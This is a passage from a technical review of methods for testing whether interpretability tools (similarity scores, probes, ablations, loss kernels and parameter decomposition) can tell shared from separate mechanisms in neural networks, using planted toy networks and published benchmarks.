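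The hidden activity W₁x becomes MW₁x, but the output stays the same. CKA is unchanged if M is a rotation, but it can change if M stretches or shears the activity, because this alters the similarities between inputs. Larger networks can also carry irrelevant parts of the input into the hidden layer and cancel them later. Braun and colleagues chose weights that solved a task perfectly while the hidden activity for the task's items formed the outline of an elephant.

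They divided all the perfect solutions into classes according to what the weights minimise. The unconstrained classes allow almost any table of similarities between inputs, and RSA scores for solutions from these classes fluctuated unpredictably, even when the two networks computed the same function. In two constrained classes, the training data determine the table completely. One class minimises the total size of the weights, and the other minimises the size of the hidden activity and the output weights. Scores were stable within each constrained class, but comparing networks across the two gave imperfect similarity even when they computed the same function.

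A similarity score is more trustworthy if something in training forces the network into a unique internal arrangement. Braun and colleagues showed that robustness to noise in the weights does this, but good generalisation and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. They suggest that favouring small weights in training may have a similar effect, which is a reason for a benchmark to include networks trained with and without a weight penalty.

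The mathematics covers only linear networks, but hidden activity can also change without changing the output in nonlinear ones. Braun and colleagues trained a nonlinear network to recognise digits, then reshaped its hidden activity into a picture of two elephants without changing any of its predicted classes on the training set. They also list changes that preserve the output exactly, such as duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or adding neurons whose outgoing weights are zero.

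The angle between subspaces is no more reliable here. In version (b) of the three-unit network, a shear can reduce the angle between the two perpendicular directions to 60 degrees, which raises the cosine from 0 to 0.5, and a matching change to the output weights keeps every answer the same. An experimenter could test a score by applying many such changes to copies of one planted network. A score that varies widely across the copies depends more on how the activity is arranged than on the function the network computes.

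*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives more reason to trust high scores. It counted two representations as functionally similar when the ratio of their accuracies was above 0.95. The probability of functional similarity approached 1 as representational similarity approached 1, but functional similarity was also common when representational similarity was low. Braun and colleagues, however, point out that a network's function can change entirely in later layers while the hidden activity stays the same. For example, two roles could read the same stored x, with one outputting x and the other −x.

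### ReSi and the comparison of whole models

The broadest test of similarity scores so far is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests are based on behaviour, and check whether models that differ more in accuracy or in their individual outputs also have less similar representations. The other four use models trained so that some pairs should be more similar than others. In the shortcut test, for example, the training data includes artificial clues that give away the right label with varying reliability. Models trained with equally reliable clues should get higher similarity scores than models trained with clues of different reliability.

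No measure did well in all three domains. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The shortcut test comes closest to testing mechanisms, since it concerns which features a model relies on. In Klabunde and colleagues' detailed results, CKA separated the groups perfectly for an image model and a graph model, scoring 1.00, but scored only 0.38 for the language model BERT. Orthogonal Procrustes showed the same pattern, scoring 1.00, 1.00 and 0.43.

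Khandait and Gerken improved on some of these results in May 2026 by comparing several layers at once. They turned each layer's table of similarities into probabilities of stepping from one input to another, multiplied the tables of several layers, and applied CKA to the products. For BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, the scores' correlation with differences in accuracy rose from −0.06 for ordinary CKA to 0.43. But their correlation with differences in output fell from 0.48 to 0.40, and for the image model ResNet18 the correlation with accuracy fell from 0.36 to 0.17. In language models, layers spread over the whole network worked best for accuracy, and the deepest layers for outputs. Someone with a new question would not know which layers to choose, and part of the improvement may come from choosing them on the benchmark.

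ReSi only partly answers a question about roles within one model, because its correct answers concern differences between whole models. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully control what the models learn, and that two models with identical behaviour could still work differently internally. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* makes a stronger claim in its abstract, that standard alignment metrics cannot distinguish networks that share circuits from networks that only produce indistinguishable outputs. Behaviour is an even worse guide for roles, since two roles can produce different outputs through one mechanism or the same outputs through two. ReSi also does not test where a computation takes place, because locations in different models do not correspond. CKA can therefore rank first in ReSi's language tests and still give the same score to a network whose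 roles share a unit and one whose roles use separate units.

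## Testing probes

A probe tests for one chosen property in particular directions, so unlike CKA it can be sensitive to where a network stores information. For a pair of roles, researchers either train a probe to identify which role is active or measure cross-role transfer, which neuroscientists call cross-condition generalisation. Only transfer is evidence about whether the roles share a mechanism.

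### Both probes on the three-unit network

All four versions of the three-unit network have the same role tag, h₃, so a probe for the role scores 100% on each, whether or not the roles share anything.

To compute transfer, we fit a linear probe to x in role P, then apply it in role Q without changing it. Of the probes that give exactly the right values in role P, we choose the one with the smallest weights, called the minimum-norm probe, which a penalty on the weights favours.

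| Version | Role probe | Weights of the x probe on h₁, h₂, h₃ | Its output in role Q | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Shared unit | 100% | 1, 0, 0 | x | 100% |
| (b) Separate units | 100% | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | chance |
| (c) Separate directions | 100% | 1/√2, 1/√2, 0 | 0 | chance |
| (d) Duplicated unit | 100% | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | x | 100% |

Like the cosine between directions, transfer is right in all four cases at the level of directions but cannot tell (b) from (c).

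Without a penalty on the weights, the transfer measured from a single probe may reflect only the random seed. In (b), h₂ is always 0 in role P, so an unpenalised probe's weight on h₂ stays at its random starting value. A slightly positive value can produce 100% transfer and a slightly negative one 0%.

### A copy that nothing reads

We can add a fourth unit to version (b) that holds x in both roles but doesn't affect the output. The hidden layer is then (x, 0, 1, x) in role P and (0, x, −1, x) in role Q. The output is still the sign of h₁ + h₂, so the roles are exactly as separate as before. But the minimum-norm probe now splits its weight equally between h₁ and h₄, so it outputs x/2 in role Q. The sign is right on every input, transfer is 100%, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the roles share a mechanism.

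A faint copy does the same damage. If h₄ holds kx, the probe's output in role Q is

$$\frac{k^2}{1+k^2}\,x$$

At k = 0.1 this is about 1% of x, and without noise the accuracy is still 100%.

Unread activity can also make a probe miss sharing. In version (a), both roles use h₁. If h₂ holds 2x in role P and −2x in role Q without affecting the output, the probe's weights on h₁ and h₂ are 1/5 and 2/5, so in role Q it outputs −3x/5 and gets every answer wrong.

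The compiled letter program with two copies can mislead in the same way, because a probe trained in role P just after the attention layer will transfer perfectly. The program can therefore be used to test any metric based on transfer. The remedy is to ablate the activity that the probe reads and see whether the network's answer changes.

### Properties the task did not need

Unread information matters more for probing if networks often keep it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks keep information about a property they have no reason to track. Their networks judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. For the tense experiment, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. For comparison, they trained the same networks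 on equally many pairs drawn from the full dataset. They then trained probes to tell past from present.

The probe scored 82.8% on one recurrent network when the network was trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% when it was trained on mixed ones, where guessing would give 50%. Results were similar for whether the subject or the object was singular or plural, and the largest drop in any comparison was under three points. Much of the information came from word embeddings (vectors for individual words) that another project had already trained. When the networks started with random embeddings, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 64%, but it still barely depended on whether tense had varied in training.

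The control was imperfect because the automatic procedure for sorting sentences by tense agreed with existing labels only 89% of the time, so some variation in tense probably remained. A synthetic task avoids this problem. The network reads two strings made of the letters a and b, and decides whether they begin with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" at a random later position in a random half of the strings, so it had no connection with the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information, and a bigger probe did not reliably find more of it.

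So the unread fourth unit is ordinary. Large language models have room for many unread units, and two roles that receive the same kind of text will probably carry many of the same ones.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

High accuracy can also come from the probe's own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activity from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn such labels by memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

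| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points in its ability to memorise. Accuracy and selectivity also favoured different layers of ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

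*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the reasoning behind this check. Its own probe scored 74.5% on a random-label task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the activity cannot encode random labels, and hence that accuracy on them measures only the probe. The objection has some merit, since a label that depends only on the word is easy to recover from any activity that identifies the word.

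This is a reason to run the control across roles too when measuring cross-role transfer. If the same words appear in both roles, a probe can memorise a label for each word in role P and score well in role Q without reading the task variable. An experimenter can train a probe on random labels in role P, test it in role Q, and subtract its score from the ordinary transfer score.

A control has to test for the particular shortcut a probe could use, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) illustrates. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Success depends on the state's position in the chain, so a probe could do well using only the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes scored an average of 0.284 higher than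 this control in one model and 0.263 higher in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

With two roles, the likely shortcut is the role tag. Suppose x is +1 on 90% of role P's inputs and 10% of role Q's. A probe trained on both roles together can reach 90% accuracy using only the tag. Shuffling x within each role preserves this imbalance, so a control probe trained on the shuffled values will also reach about 90%, which shows that the tag alone is enough for that accuracy.

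None of this shows that the fourth unit's copy of x is unread. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reasonably treats high selectivity as a sign that the activity genuinely encodes a property. But the fourth unit does encode x, so a probe can have high selectivity there even though the rest of the network doesn't read that copy.

### Circuit probing on two tasks with a common variable

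Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, came closer to testing probes on shared mechanisms. They trained a one-layer transformer on two arithmetic tasks with inputs a, b and c. Both tasks depend on the remainder of a divided by 29. Task 1 also depends on the remainder of b divided by 31, and Task 2 on the remainder of c divided by 23. The weights were learned freely, however, so the network could use the same computation of a's remainder for both tasks but did not have to.

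Linear probes found only the two variables that each task needed. Nonlinear probes also found the third, which was irrelevant to the task.

*Circuit probing* looks for the neurons that compute a variable instead of reading the variable from finished activity:

1. Freeze the network and choose one attention or MLP block.
2. Learn a mask that keeps or deletes each neuron, so that the block's outputs cluster by the value of the variable. A penalty keeps the mask small.
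3. Store one output vector for each value, and classify new inputs by the nearest stored vector.
4. Delete the neurons that the mask kept, and test the network on its tasks.

Lepori and colleagues compared the last step with *amnesic probing*, which erases everything a linear probe could use to read the variable. The accuracies after each intervention were:

| Variable removed | Circuit deleted: task 1 | Circuit deleted: task 2 | Information erased: task 1 | Information erased: task 2 |
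|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common variable, located in task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Common variable, located in task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| Task 1's own variable | 3.2% | 28.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Task 2's own variable | 48% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 4.5% |

Deleting circuits gave the expected pattern, but the separation was partial, since the task that should have survived kept only 28% or 48% accuracy. Erasing information destroyed performance on both tasks every time. The circuits for the two private variables differed in just one weight matrix of the attention block, and Lepori and colleagues deleted weights only in that matrix, which favours a dissociation.

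Another of their experiments shows that linear probes can also detect variables a network does not use. A transformer trained to compute a² + b modulo 113 has no use for b², yet linear and nonlinear probes both decoded b² with 100% accuracy. The network must represent b, and a probe that can identify b can learn to map it to its square. Circuit probing scored 54.9% for b², close to its chance level of 50%. Erasing b² lowered the network's accuracy because it also removed information about b, so both the probes and the erasure would wrongly suggest that the network uses b².

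Lepori and colleagues caution that their method can provide evidence that a network performs a computation, but not yet that it doesn't. This is a problem for a separation metric, because calling two roles separate partly means claiming that role Q does not use role P's circuit.

### An old skill beneath a new one

Fine-tuning, which means further training on a new task, creates a natural pair of roles to compare: the old behaviour and the new one. The new behaviour may replace the old mechanism or reuse it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using networks whose original skill they knew, including some compiled with Tracr.

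One compiled network counted the letter a in a string. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to count b instead. In some training sets, the number of b's always exceeded the number of a's by a fixed amount, so the network could keep its old counter and add a constant. They call such a small addition to an old skill a *wrapper*. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, the attention head still attended to a. Its pattern changed only when the learning rate was high and the training set lacked the fixed difference between the counts.

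Jain and colleagues also applied linear probes to a second kind of network, a six-block transformer with about 3 million parameters, trained to count letters in strings from an artificial grammar. In pretraining, 99.9% of the counting examples required the number of a's and 0.1% the number of b's. They then fine-tuned the network to count b's on data in which strings often had exactly one more b than a. They trained a probe on each block's output to recover the number of a's, and evaluated it on strings without that regularity, so that the number of a's could not be inferred from the number of b's. In most settings, the number of a's remained about as readable as before fine-tuning. It became less readable when they combined the higher learning rate with pretraining that had rarely required counting b's.

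The probe alone can't rule out that the old counter survived but the network no longer used it. Jain and colleagues got causal evidence by pruning the neurons whose removal should most reduce the error on counting a. After fine-tuning at the low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old skill and impaired the new one. They had selected the neurons for this effect, but it is hard to see how deleting so few could create a counter from nothing. The most likely explanation is that the new behaviour used the old counter.

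The study by Jain and colleagues is a good example of how to use a probe, because the probe locates a candidate and an intervention then tests whether the network depends on it. The study is weaker as a test of probes, because the probing results come from networks that learned their counters rather than from the compiled networks, where Jain and colleagues would have known exactly which directions held the count before fine-tuning began.

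### Probe-based scores on 16,384 known features

The largest comparison of probe-based scores with known answers concerns *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector into a longer vector of latents, most of them zero, and reconstructs the original from it. Ideally, each latent stands for one feature, but good reconstruction does not ensure this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated activation vectors from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Three types of autoencoder explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features.

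In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a more realistic generator, with features that overlap, correlate and form hierarchies. They describe it as a lower-bound test, since an autoencoder that fails on activity built from linear features is very unlikely to work on a real language model. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used a version with 16,384 features to audit three popular scores. He trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 latents each, and measured their true quality by how closely their directions matched the known features.

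*Sparse probing* trains a probe on only k latents to detect a feature. *Targeted probe perturbation* trains a probe for each of four related features, zeroes the N latents that matter most to one probe, and measures how much more that probe suffers than the other three. *Spurious correlation removal* trains a probe on data in which two features always occur together, zeroes the N latents tied to the unwanted one, and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. The rank correlations with true quality were:

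| Score | Small k or N | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal (N = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well, but with 16 latents it gave nearly every autoencoder a score above 99%, even though their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Its scores correlated only weakly with quality on rare features that the autoencoders were too small to cover, as they should. Targeted probe perturbation wrongly tracked quality better on those uncovered features than on the covered ones. Spurious correlation removal, at its standard setting of N = 10, ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends abandoning both intervention scores, targeted probe perturbation and spurious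 correlation removal.

The failure of targeted probe perturbation is the most relevant here because, like a dissociation test, the score disables some components and checks whether the damage is confined to one target. But it measures the damage on probes rather than on the network's behaviour, so adding an intervention does not by itself make a probe-based score trustworthy.

The audit can't show how well such scores detect sharing, because its known answer is a list of features rather than a pair of roles, and no further computation uses the synthetic activity. Every feature is therefore present and readable but unused, like the fourth unit in the example above. Testing transfer would take at least three planted networks: one with a shared variable, one with separate variables, and one with separate variables plus a copy that no later computation uses. Of these, a probe is likely to give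 the wrong result on the third.

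## Testing ablation of units, directions and weights

Unread activity can distort the results of a probe but not those of an ablation, because ablation measures the network's answers. For instance, deleting the unread copy of x from the four-unit network harms neither role. But the result of an ablation depends on what the experimenter removes and what replaces it.

### What to put in place of the removed activity

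*Zero ablation* sets the activity to 0. *Mean ablation* sets it to its average over a set of inputs. *Counterfactual ablation* is an interchange intervention that replaces it with the activity from an input with a different correct answer. When the other input is chosen at random, researchers usually call the method *resample ablation*.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these methods on one scale. They studied how language models judge statements true or false, and paired each statement with one that differs only in the fact it asserts and has the opposite answer. Suppose a unit has activity a on a statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m and difference Δ = a′ − a. Setting the unit to the value v then gives a dose of

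$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the unit unchanged, and a dose of −1 replaces its value with its value on the partner statement. At 0, the unit carries no information about which of the two statements the model was given.

For example, suppose a unit's activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, and the model answers "true" when the activation is above 2. Setting the unit to zero gives a dose of −2 on true statements and +2 on false ones. The model now answers "false" to every statement, so it gets the true ones wrong and the false ones right. If role P's test statements are mostly true and role Q's are mostly false, zeroing the unit impairs P and spares Q, although both roles depend on it equally.

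Mean ablation over a balanced set would set this unit to 2, which is a dose of 0 for both statements. In real models the average is near the midpoint for a typical pair, but Ahmad and colleagues note that a pair with a small difference can still receive a very large dose. Only a swap with the matched partner gives every pair the same dose. Earlier, in the compiled letter program, zeroing an idle copy broke a role that never used it.

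### Removing one unit at a time

If an ablation impairs P and spares Q, P may simply be the harder role, since partial damage to a shared mechanism can disrupt the harder role first. A second ablation that impairs only Q makes this explanation much less likely. That is why researchers look for a double dissociation and don't settle for half of one. Zeroing single units in the three-unit network gives these results:

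| Version | Without h₁ | Without h₂ | Double dissociation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Shared unit | both roles fail | neither fails | no |
| (b) Separate units | only P fails | only Q fails | yes |
| (c) Separate directions | both roles fail | neither fails | no |
| (d) Duplicated unit | neither fails | neither fails | no |

The results for (a) and (c) are identical, so this test cannot detect separation at the level of directions. It also misses the redundancy in (d).

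Zeroing both units at once reveals that redundancy, because both roles then fail, but a large network has far too many combinations of units to try. A counterfactual swap also reveals it. Replacing h₁ = x with −x makes the sum h₁ + h₂ equal to 0, which counts as a failure, and swapping h₂ does the same. But the swap doesn't help with (c), because it gives the same pattern there as in (a).

To handle (c), the experimenter has to remove directions instead of units. If u is a vector of length 1, removing its direction changes the activity h to

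$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

In (c), role P stores x along (1, 1, 0)/√2. Removing this direction turns P's activity into (0, 0, r), so P fails, but it leaves Q's activity unchanged. Removing (1, −1, 0)/√2 makes only Q fail, which restores the double dissociation. In (d), removing (1, 1, 0)/√2 makes both roles fail, which is the correct result. Directional ablation therefore classifies all four versions correctly at the level of directions, provided the experimenter knows which directions to remove.

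### Searching for directions to remove

The directions in a trained network are unknown, so Saha and colleagues search for them. They look for a matrix T that transforms the activity h into z = Th, so that z splits into a part for role A, a part for role B and a remainder. T is a permutation of the units at their unit level of modularity, a rotation at the orthogonal level and a general invertible matrix at the linear level.

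For recurrent networks, the procedure is:

1. Train T together with two simple readouts, so that each part of z is enough to produce the correct output for its own role.
2. Run the original network on new trials. At every time step, compute z, set one part to zero and convert back with the inverse of T.
3. Measure the accuracy of both roles, then repeat with the other part.

The *double dissociation index* summarises the result:

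$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(\min(\Delta_A, \Delta_B) - \max(\delta_A, \delta_B),\ 0\big)$$

Here Δ_A is the accuracy role A loses when the experimenter removes A's own part, and δ_A is the accuracy it loses when the experimenter removes B's part. The index compares the smaller of the two intended losses with the larger of the two unintended ones, so a large intended loss in one role cannot make up for a small one in the other.

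In one experiment, a network with 256 units saw noisy motion and colour signals and had to report whichever one a cue indicated. The average accuracies were:

| Part removed | Motion task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion part | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour part | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended loss is 31.4 points and the larger unintended loss is 3.6 points, so the index is 0.28. The measure can approach 1, but its maximum for this task is about 0.37. Each task has only two answers, so a network reduced to guessing still scores 50%, a loss of 37 points. The index is therefore about three quarters of its maximum. Anyone who compares indices across tasks should first divide each by its maximum.

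Only general invertible matrices produced this result. With permutations and rotations, the index stayed near zero.

Saha and colleagues also trained networks on eleven tasks at once, with either softplus or tanh as the activation function. They compared two of the tasks, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and picking the stronger of two stimuli. In softplus networks, the index was 0.59 for units, 0.73 for the orthogonal decomposition and 0.70 for the linear one. In tanh networks, it was 0.00 when they assigned units by how much each unit varied in either task, and 0.08 when they used a learned permutation. The orthogonal decomposition raised it to 0.37 and the linear one to 0.47. The tanh networks thus resemble version (c), with a separation that unit ablation misses.

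Every rotation is also an invertible linear map, so the best linear decomposition of the softplus networks must score at least 0.73. The search found one that scored only 0.70, so it evidently doesn't always find the best split, and a low index can mean that the search failed.

Even when the index is high, a double dissociation shows only that the tasks rely on some separate parts, not that they share nothing. In the motion and colour networks, removing the remainder lowered performance on both tasks by about 15 points, so these networks have parts that mainly serve one task and other parts that serve both.

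Probing and ablation gave very different results in the same networks. Single directions found by regression explained 77% of the variance in the strength of the motion signal and 76% in that of the colour signal. Removing those directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Can the search invent a separation?

A flexible search might find separable directions even in a network whose roles share everything. In the shared-unit version (a), for example, suppose x is +1 on 90% of inputs in both roles. The directions (1, 0, 1)/√2 and (1, 0, −1)/√2 mix x with the role tag. The tag is constant within each role, so each direction is enough to recover x and therefore satisfies the training objective.

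Removing (1, 0, 1)/√2 changes h₁ from x to (x − r)/2. In role P, where r is +1, this is 0 whenever x is +1, so accuracy falls to 10%. In role Q it is positive whenever x is +1, so accuracy is 90%. Removing the other direction gives 90% in P and 10% in Q. The index is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, even though the two roles use the same unit in the same way, because each ablation mixes the role tag into the output and this lowers accuracy in a different role each time.

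Balancing the inputs fixes this example, because accuracy in both roles then falls to 50% under either ablation and the index is 0. Replacing the activity along the direction with its value from another input in the same role also works, because it cancels the tag. In the motion and colour task, the signals were symmetric around zero, so this error should not have arisen there.

Saha and colleagues ran several controls for the general worry. In the eleven-task networks, they compared picking the stronger stimulus with two tasks that seem to need the same comparison. One adds a delay between the stimuli, and the other adds a second set of stimuli that the network must ignore. They searched over many settings and kept the best index for each pair:

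| Second task | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Respond in the opposite direction | 0.704 | 0.472 |
| Same comparison with a delay | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| Same comparison with stimuli to ignore | 0.048 | 0.002 |

The search does not produce a double dissociation for every pair. But the expected sharing is inferred from the design of the tasks, and networks trained on double addition learned two separate adders where one would have been enough. The low scores could result from shared mechanisms or from a failed search.

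Other controls used ten of the motion and colour networks, where the learned decompositions had an average index of 0.261. For each learned matrix, the researchers tried 100 random matrices that stretched the activity by the same amounts but in random directions, and these averaged 0.0009. Decompositions trained on shuffled targets averaged 0.010. Flexibility alone therefore does not explain the result. The controls are less informative about a split like the one in version (a), because that split also depends on training with the correct targets.

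The control closest to a known answer used images of digits in 100 styles. The same kind of search separated an image's content from its style, but could not separate its content from its digit category, which the content determines. The researchers measured this by retrieving similar images, without ablating anything, so the control tests information more than mechanism.

During training, the researchers saved whichever decomposition did best on an approximation of the index, which favours finding separation. They ran the final ablations on held-out trials, which limits this bias but doesn't remove it. They didn't include a control network with planted sharing, such as one with a fixed adder for both pairs of numbers.

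### When other components compensate

When part of a trained language model is ablated, other components often compensate for some of the effect, which is usually called *self-repair* or *backup behaviour*. The first known case was in GPT-2 small, in the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation there to two heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to output. When the heads that promote the name are ablated, these two have less to suppress. Other heads compensate by attending more to the name and copying it.

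Self-repair also occurs on ordinary text, not just on one task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated individual attention heads of the model Pythia-1B on a million tokens of such text. For many heads in later layers, the output changed less than the head's direct contribution would predict, although the repair was incomplete.

It would be natural to think that the backup components react to the damage. Ahmad and colleagues argue that they were already working against the ablated component beforehand. In four language models, they found one or two neurons responsible for over half of the true-or-false verdict, and changed the dose to those neurons in steps. The contribution of a later component r followed a straight line:

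$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

When γ_r is negative, the component is a *counterweight*, which opposes the verdict more strongly as the main neurons support it more strongly. Removing the main neurons' signal weakens this opposition, which looks like a repair. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at two intermediate doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 across models.

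The straight line is evidence against a backup that switches on only after serious damage. But any smooth curve would look nearly straight over such a short range. The main experiment also covers only one task, which has a one-word answer. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test fitted the law, and all seven were counterweights.

Compensation can make shared mechanisms look separate. Suppose the right answer leads the wrong one by 8 points in both roles, and a shared component contributes 10 points to that lead. In role P, a counterweight cancels 4 of those 10 points, but only while the component is present. Removing the component therefore lowers P's lead by 6 points, to 2, and P still answers correctly. Q has no counterweight, so its lead falls by 10 points and it fails. If a second shared component has the same effects but its counterweight is in Q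 instead of P, removing that component makes only P fail. Together the two ablations give a double dissociation, even though both components serve both roles.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups directly by removing a set of main components and checking which others then matter more. In GPT-2 small, it ranked a backup head documented in earlier research above another head 94% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the heads removed first were random ones that did as much damage as the main ones, the figure was 43%. Adding four irrelevant heads to the correct set lowered it to 74%, so the method needs a fairly accurate idea of the main mechanism. The documented backups were also identified by earlier ablation experiments, not built into the network by design.

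*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed an entire circuit and searched the rest of the model for a replacement. It found almost nothing in any of four models, but cautions that the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

Training can also plant a backup in a network. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, trained a small transformer with two attention layers to copy a number. During training, they randomly switched off either layer 40% of the time, but never both at once. The network had to learn the copying in each layer, so either layer is enough. This is a trained version of the duplicated unit in (d), and an ablation method should find that removing either layer alone has little effect, but removing both stops the copying.

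### Changing all the weights slightly

Ablation can also target weights, as the learned masks for double addition did. A gentler method changes every weight a little and records which inputs suffer together. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, define the similarity of two inputs z and z′ as the covariance of their losses under such changes:

$$K(z, z') = \mathrm{Cov}_{w}\big[\ell(z; w),\ \ell(z'; w)\big]$$

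The weights w come from a random process that prefers weights with a low total loss and close to the trained weights w*. Their probability is proportional to

$$\exp(-\beta L(w)) \cdot \exp\left(-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

where L is the total training loss, and β and γ control how strictly the process enforces the two preferences. If the same changes raise the loss on both inputs, K is positive.

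Adam and colleagues prove that K is zero between two roles whose losses depend on disjoint sets of weights. The total loss is then a sum of one term for each set, so the two sets, and therefore the two losses, vary independently.

The converse does not hold, because K can be zero even when both roles depend on every weight. Suppose w* is zero, role P's loss is (w₁ + w₂)² and role Q's is (w₁ − w₂)². The total loss is then 2w₁² + 2w₂², so the random weights spread equally in all directions. This makes w₁ + w₂ independent of w₁ − w₂, so K is zero. The example is the weight version of (c), where the roles use the same units in different directions. A zero covariance therefore shows at most that the roles depend on different directions in weight space.

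To test the method, Adam and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to add and to divide modulo 97. They gave each operation its own vocabulary to encourage separate mechanisms, and computed the kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each task. The inputs formed one cluster for addition and one for division, plus a small cluster for divisions of zero. Covariances were close to zero between the tasks and much larger within a task.

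Separate mechanisms would produce this pattern, but Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the network well enough to establish that its mechanisms for addition and division are disjoint. The separate vocabularies also make the result harder to interpret, because they give each task its own input weights. If most of the variation in the losses comes from those weights, the covariance between tasks could be low even if both tasks use the same mechanism later in the network. Testing the kernel on two networks with fixed wiring, one with a shared module and one without, would show whether it can distinguish shared from separate mechanisms.

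The kernel also shows only correlation, and its results depend on settings such as γ. Adam and colleagues recommend using it to find candidates that other experiments can test.

### Splitting the weights into removable components

Weight masks have the same blind spot as unit ablation. *Parameter decomposition* instead searches for the right pieces to delete. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

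$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{T}$$

Each component reads the activity along one direction, V_c, and writes along another, U_c. A second network, trained at the same time, predicts which components matter for a given input. Training minimizes the number of components that matter for each input, and requires that deleting any combination of the others leaves the output unchanged. Two roles share a component if it matters to both.

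Vigouroux and Sharkey developed a targeted version that uses less compute. It finds only the components for chosen inputs and leaves the rest of each matrix in one large block. They tested it on a toy network with 100 input features. The full method finds 100 components in this network's first matrix, one per feature. When they targeted features 5, 10 and 15, the new version recovered exactly the three matching components in about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for the full method.

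The targeted method agrees with the full one and with the design of the task, which is a good result. But it is less conclusive than recovering hand-written weights, because the network learned its weights and part of the evidence that it has 100 mechanisms comes from parameter decomposition itself.

A smaller toy network shows how decomposing a network separately for each role can mislead. It compresses five inputs into two dimensions, passes them through a middle matrix that leaves them unchanged, and expands them again. The full method splits the middle matrix into two components that are active on every input, but targeting input 2 alone recovers only the slice of the matrix that input 2 passes through. Separate decompositions for two inputs would therefore give different slices, and the matrix would look separate although every input uses it. Targeting inputs 1, 2 and 3 together recovered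 the whole matrix, so it is safer to decompose both roles at once.

In a transformer with four blocks, Vigouroux and Sharkey compared how the model completes "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", two common lines of Python code. Of the 77 components in the joint decomposition, 18 matched components found for the first line alone, 19 matched components found for the second line alone, and 32 matched both. Nobody knows the correct number of components, and these counts depend on how finely the method divides the model. The full decomposition had found 1,708 active components for the same two lines.

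A larger transformer, with 12 blocks, provides stronger causal evidence. It completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Deleting components specific to one of these lines could erase its completion with almost no effect on other text. The researchers then exchanged the output directions of two pairs of components, one pair in an attention block and one in an MLP block, and the model swapped the two completions. The exchange is a stricter test than deletion because training the decomposition does not directly optimise for it, but the researchers tried it only on these two pairs.

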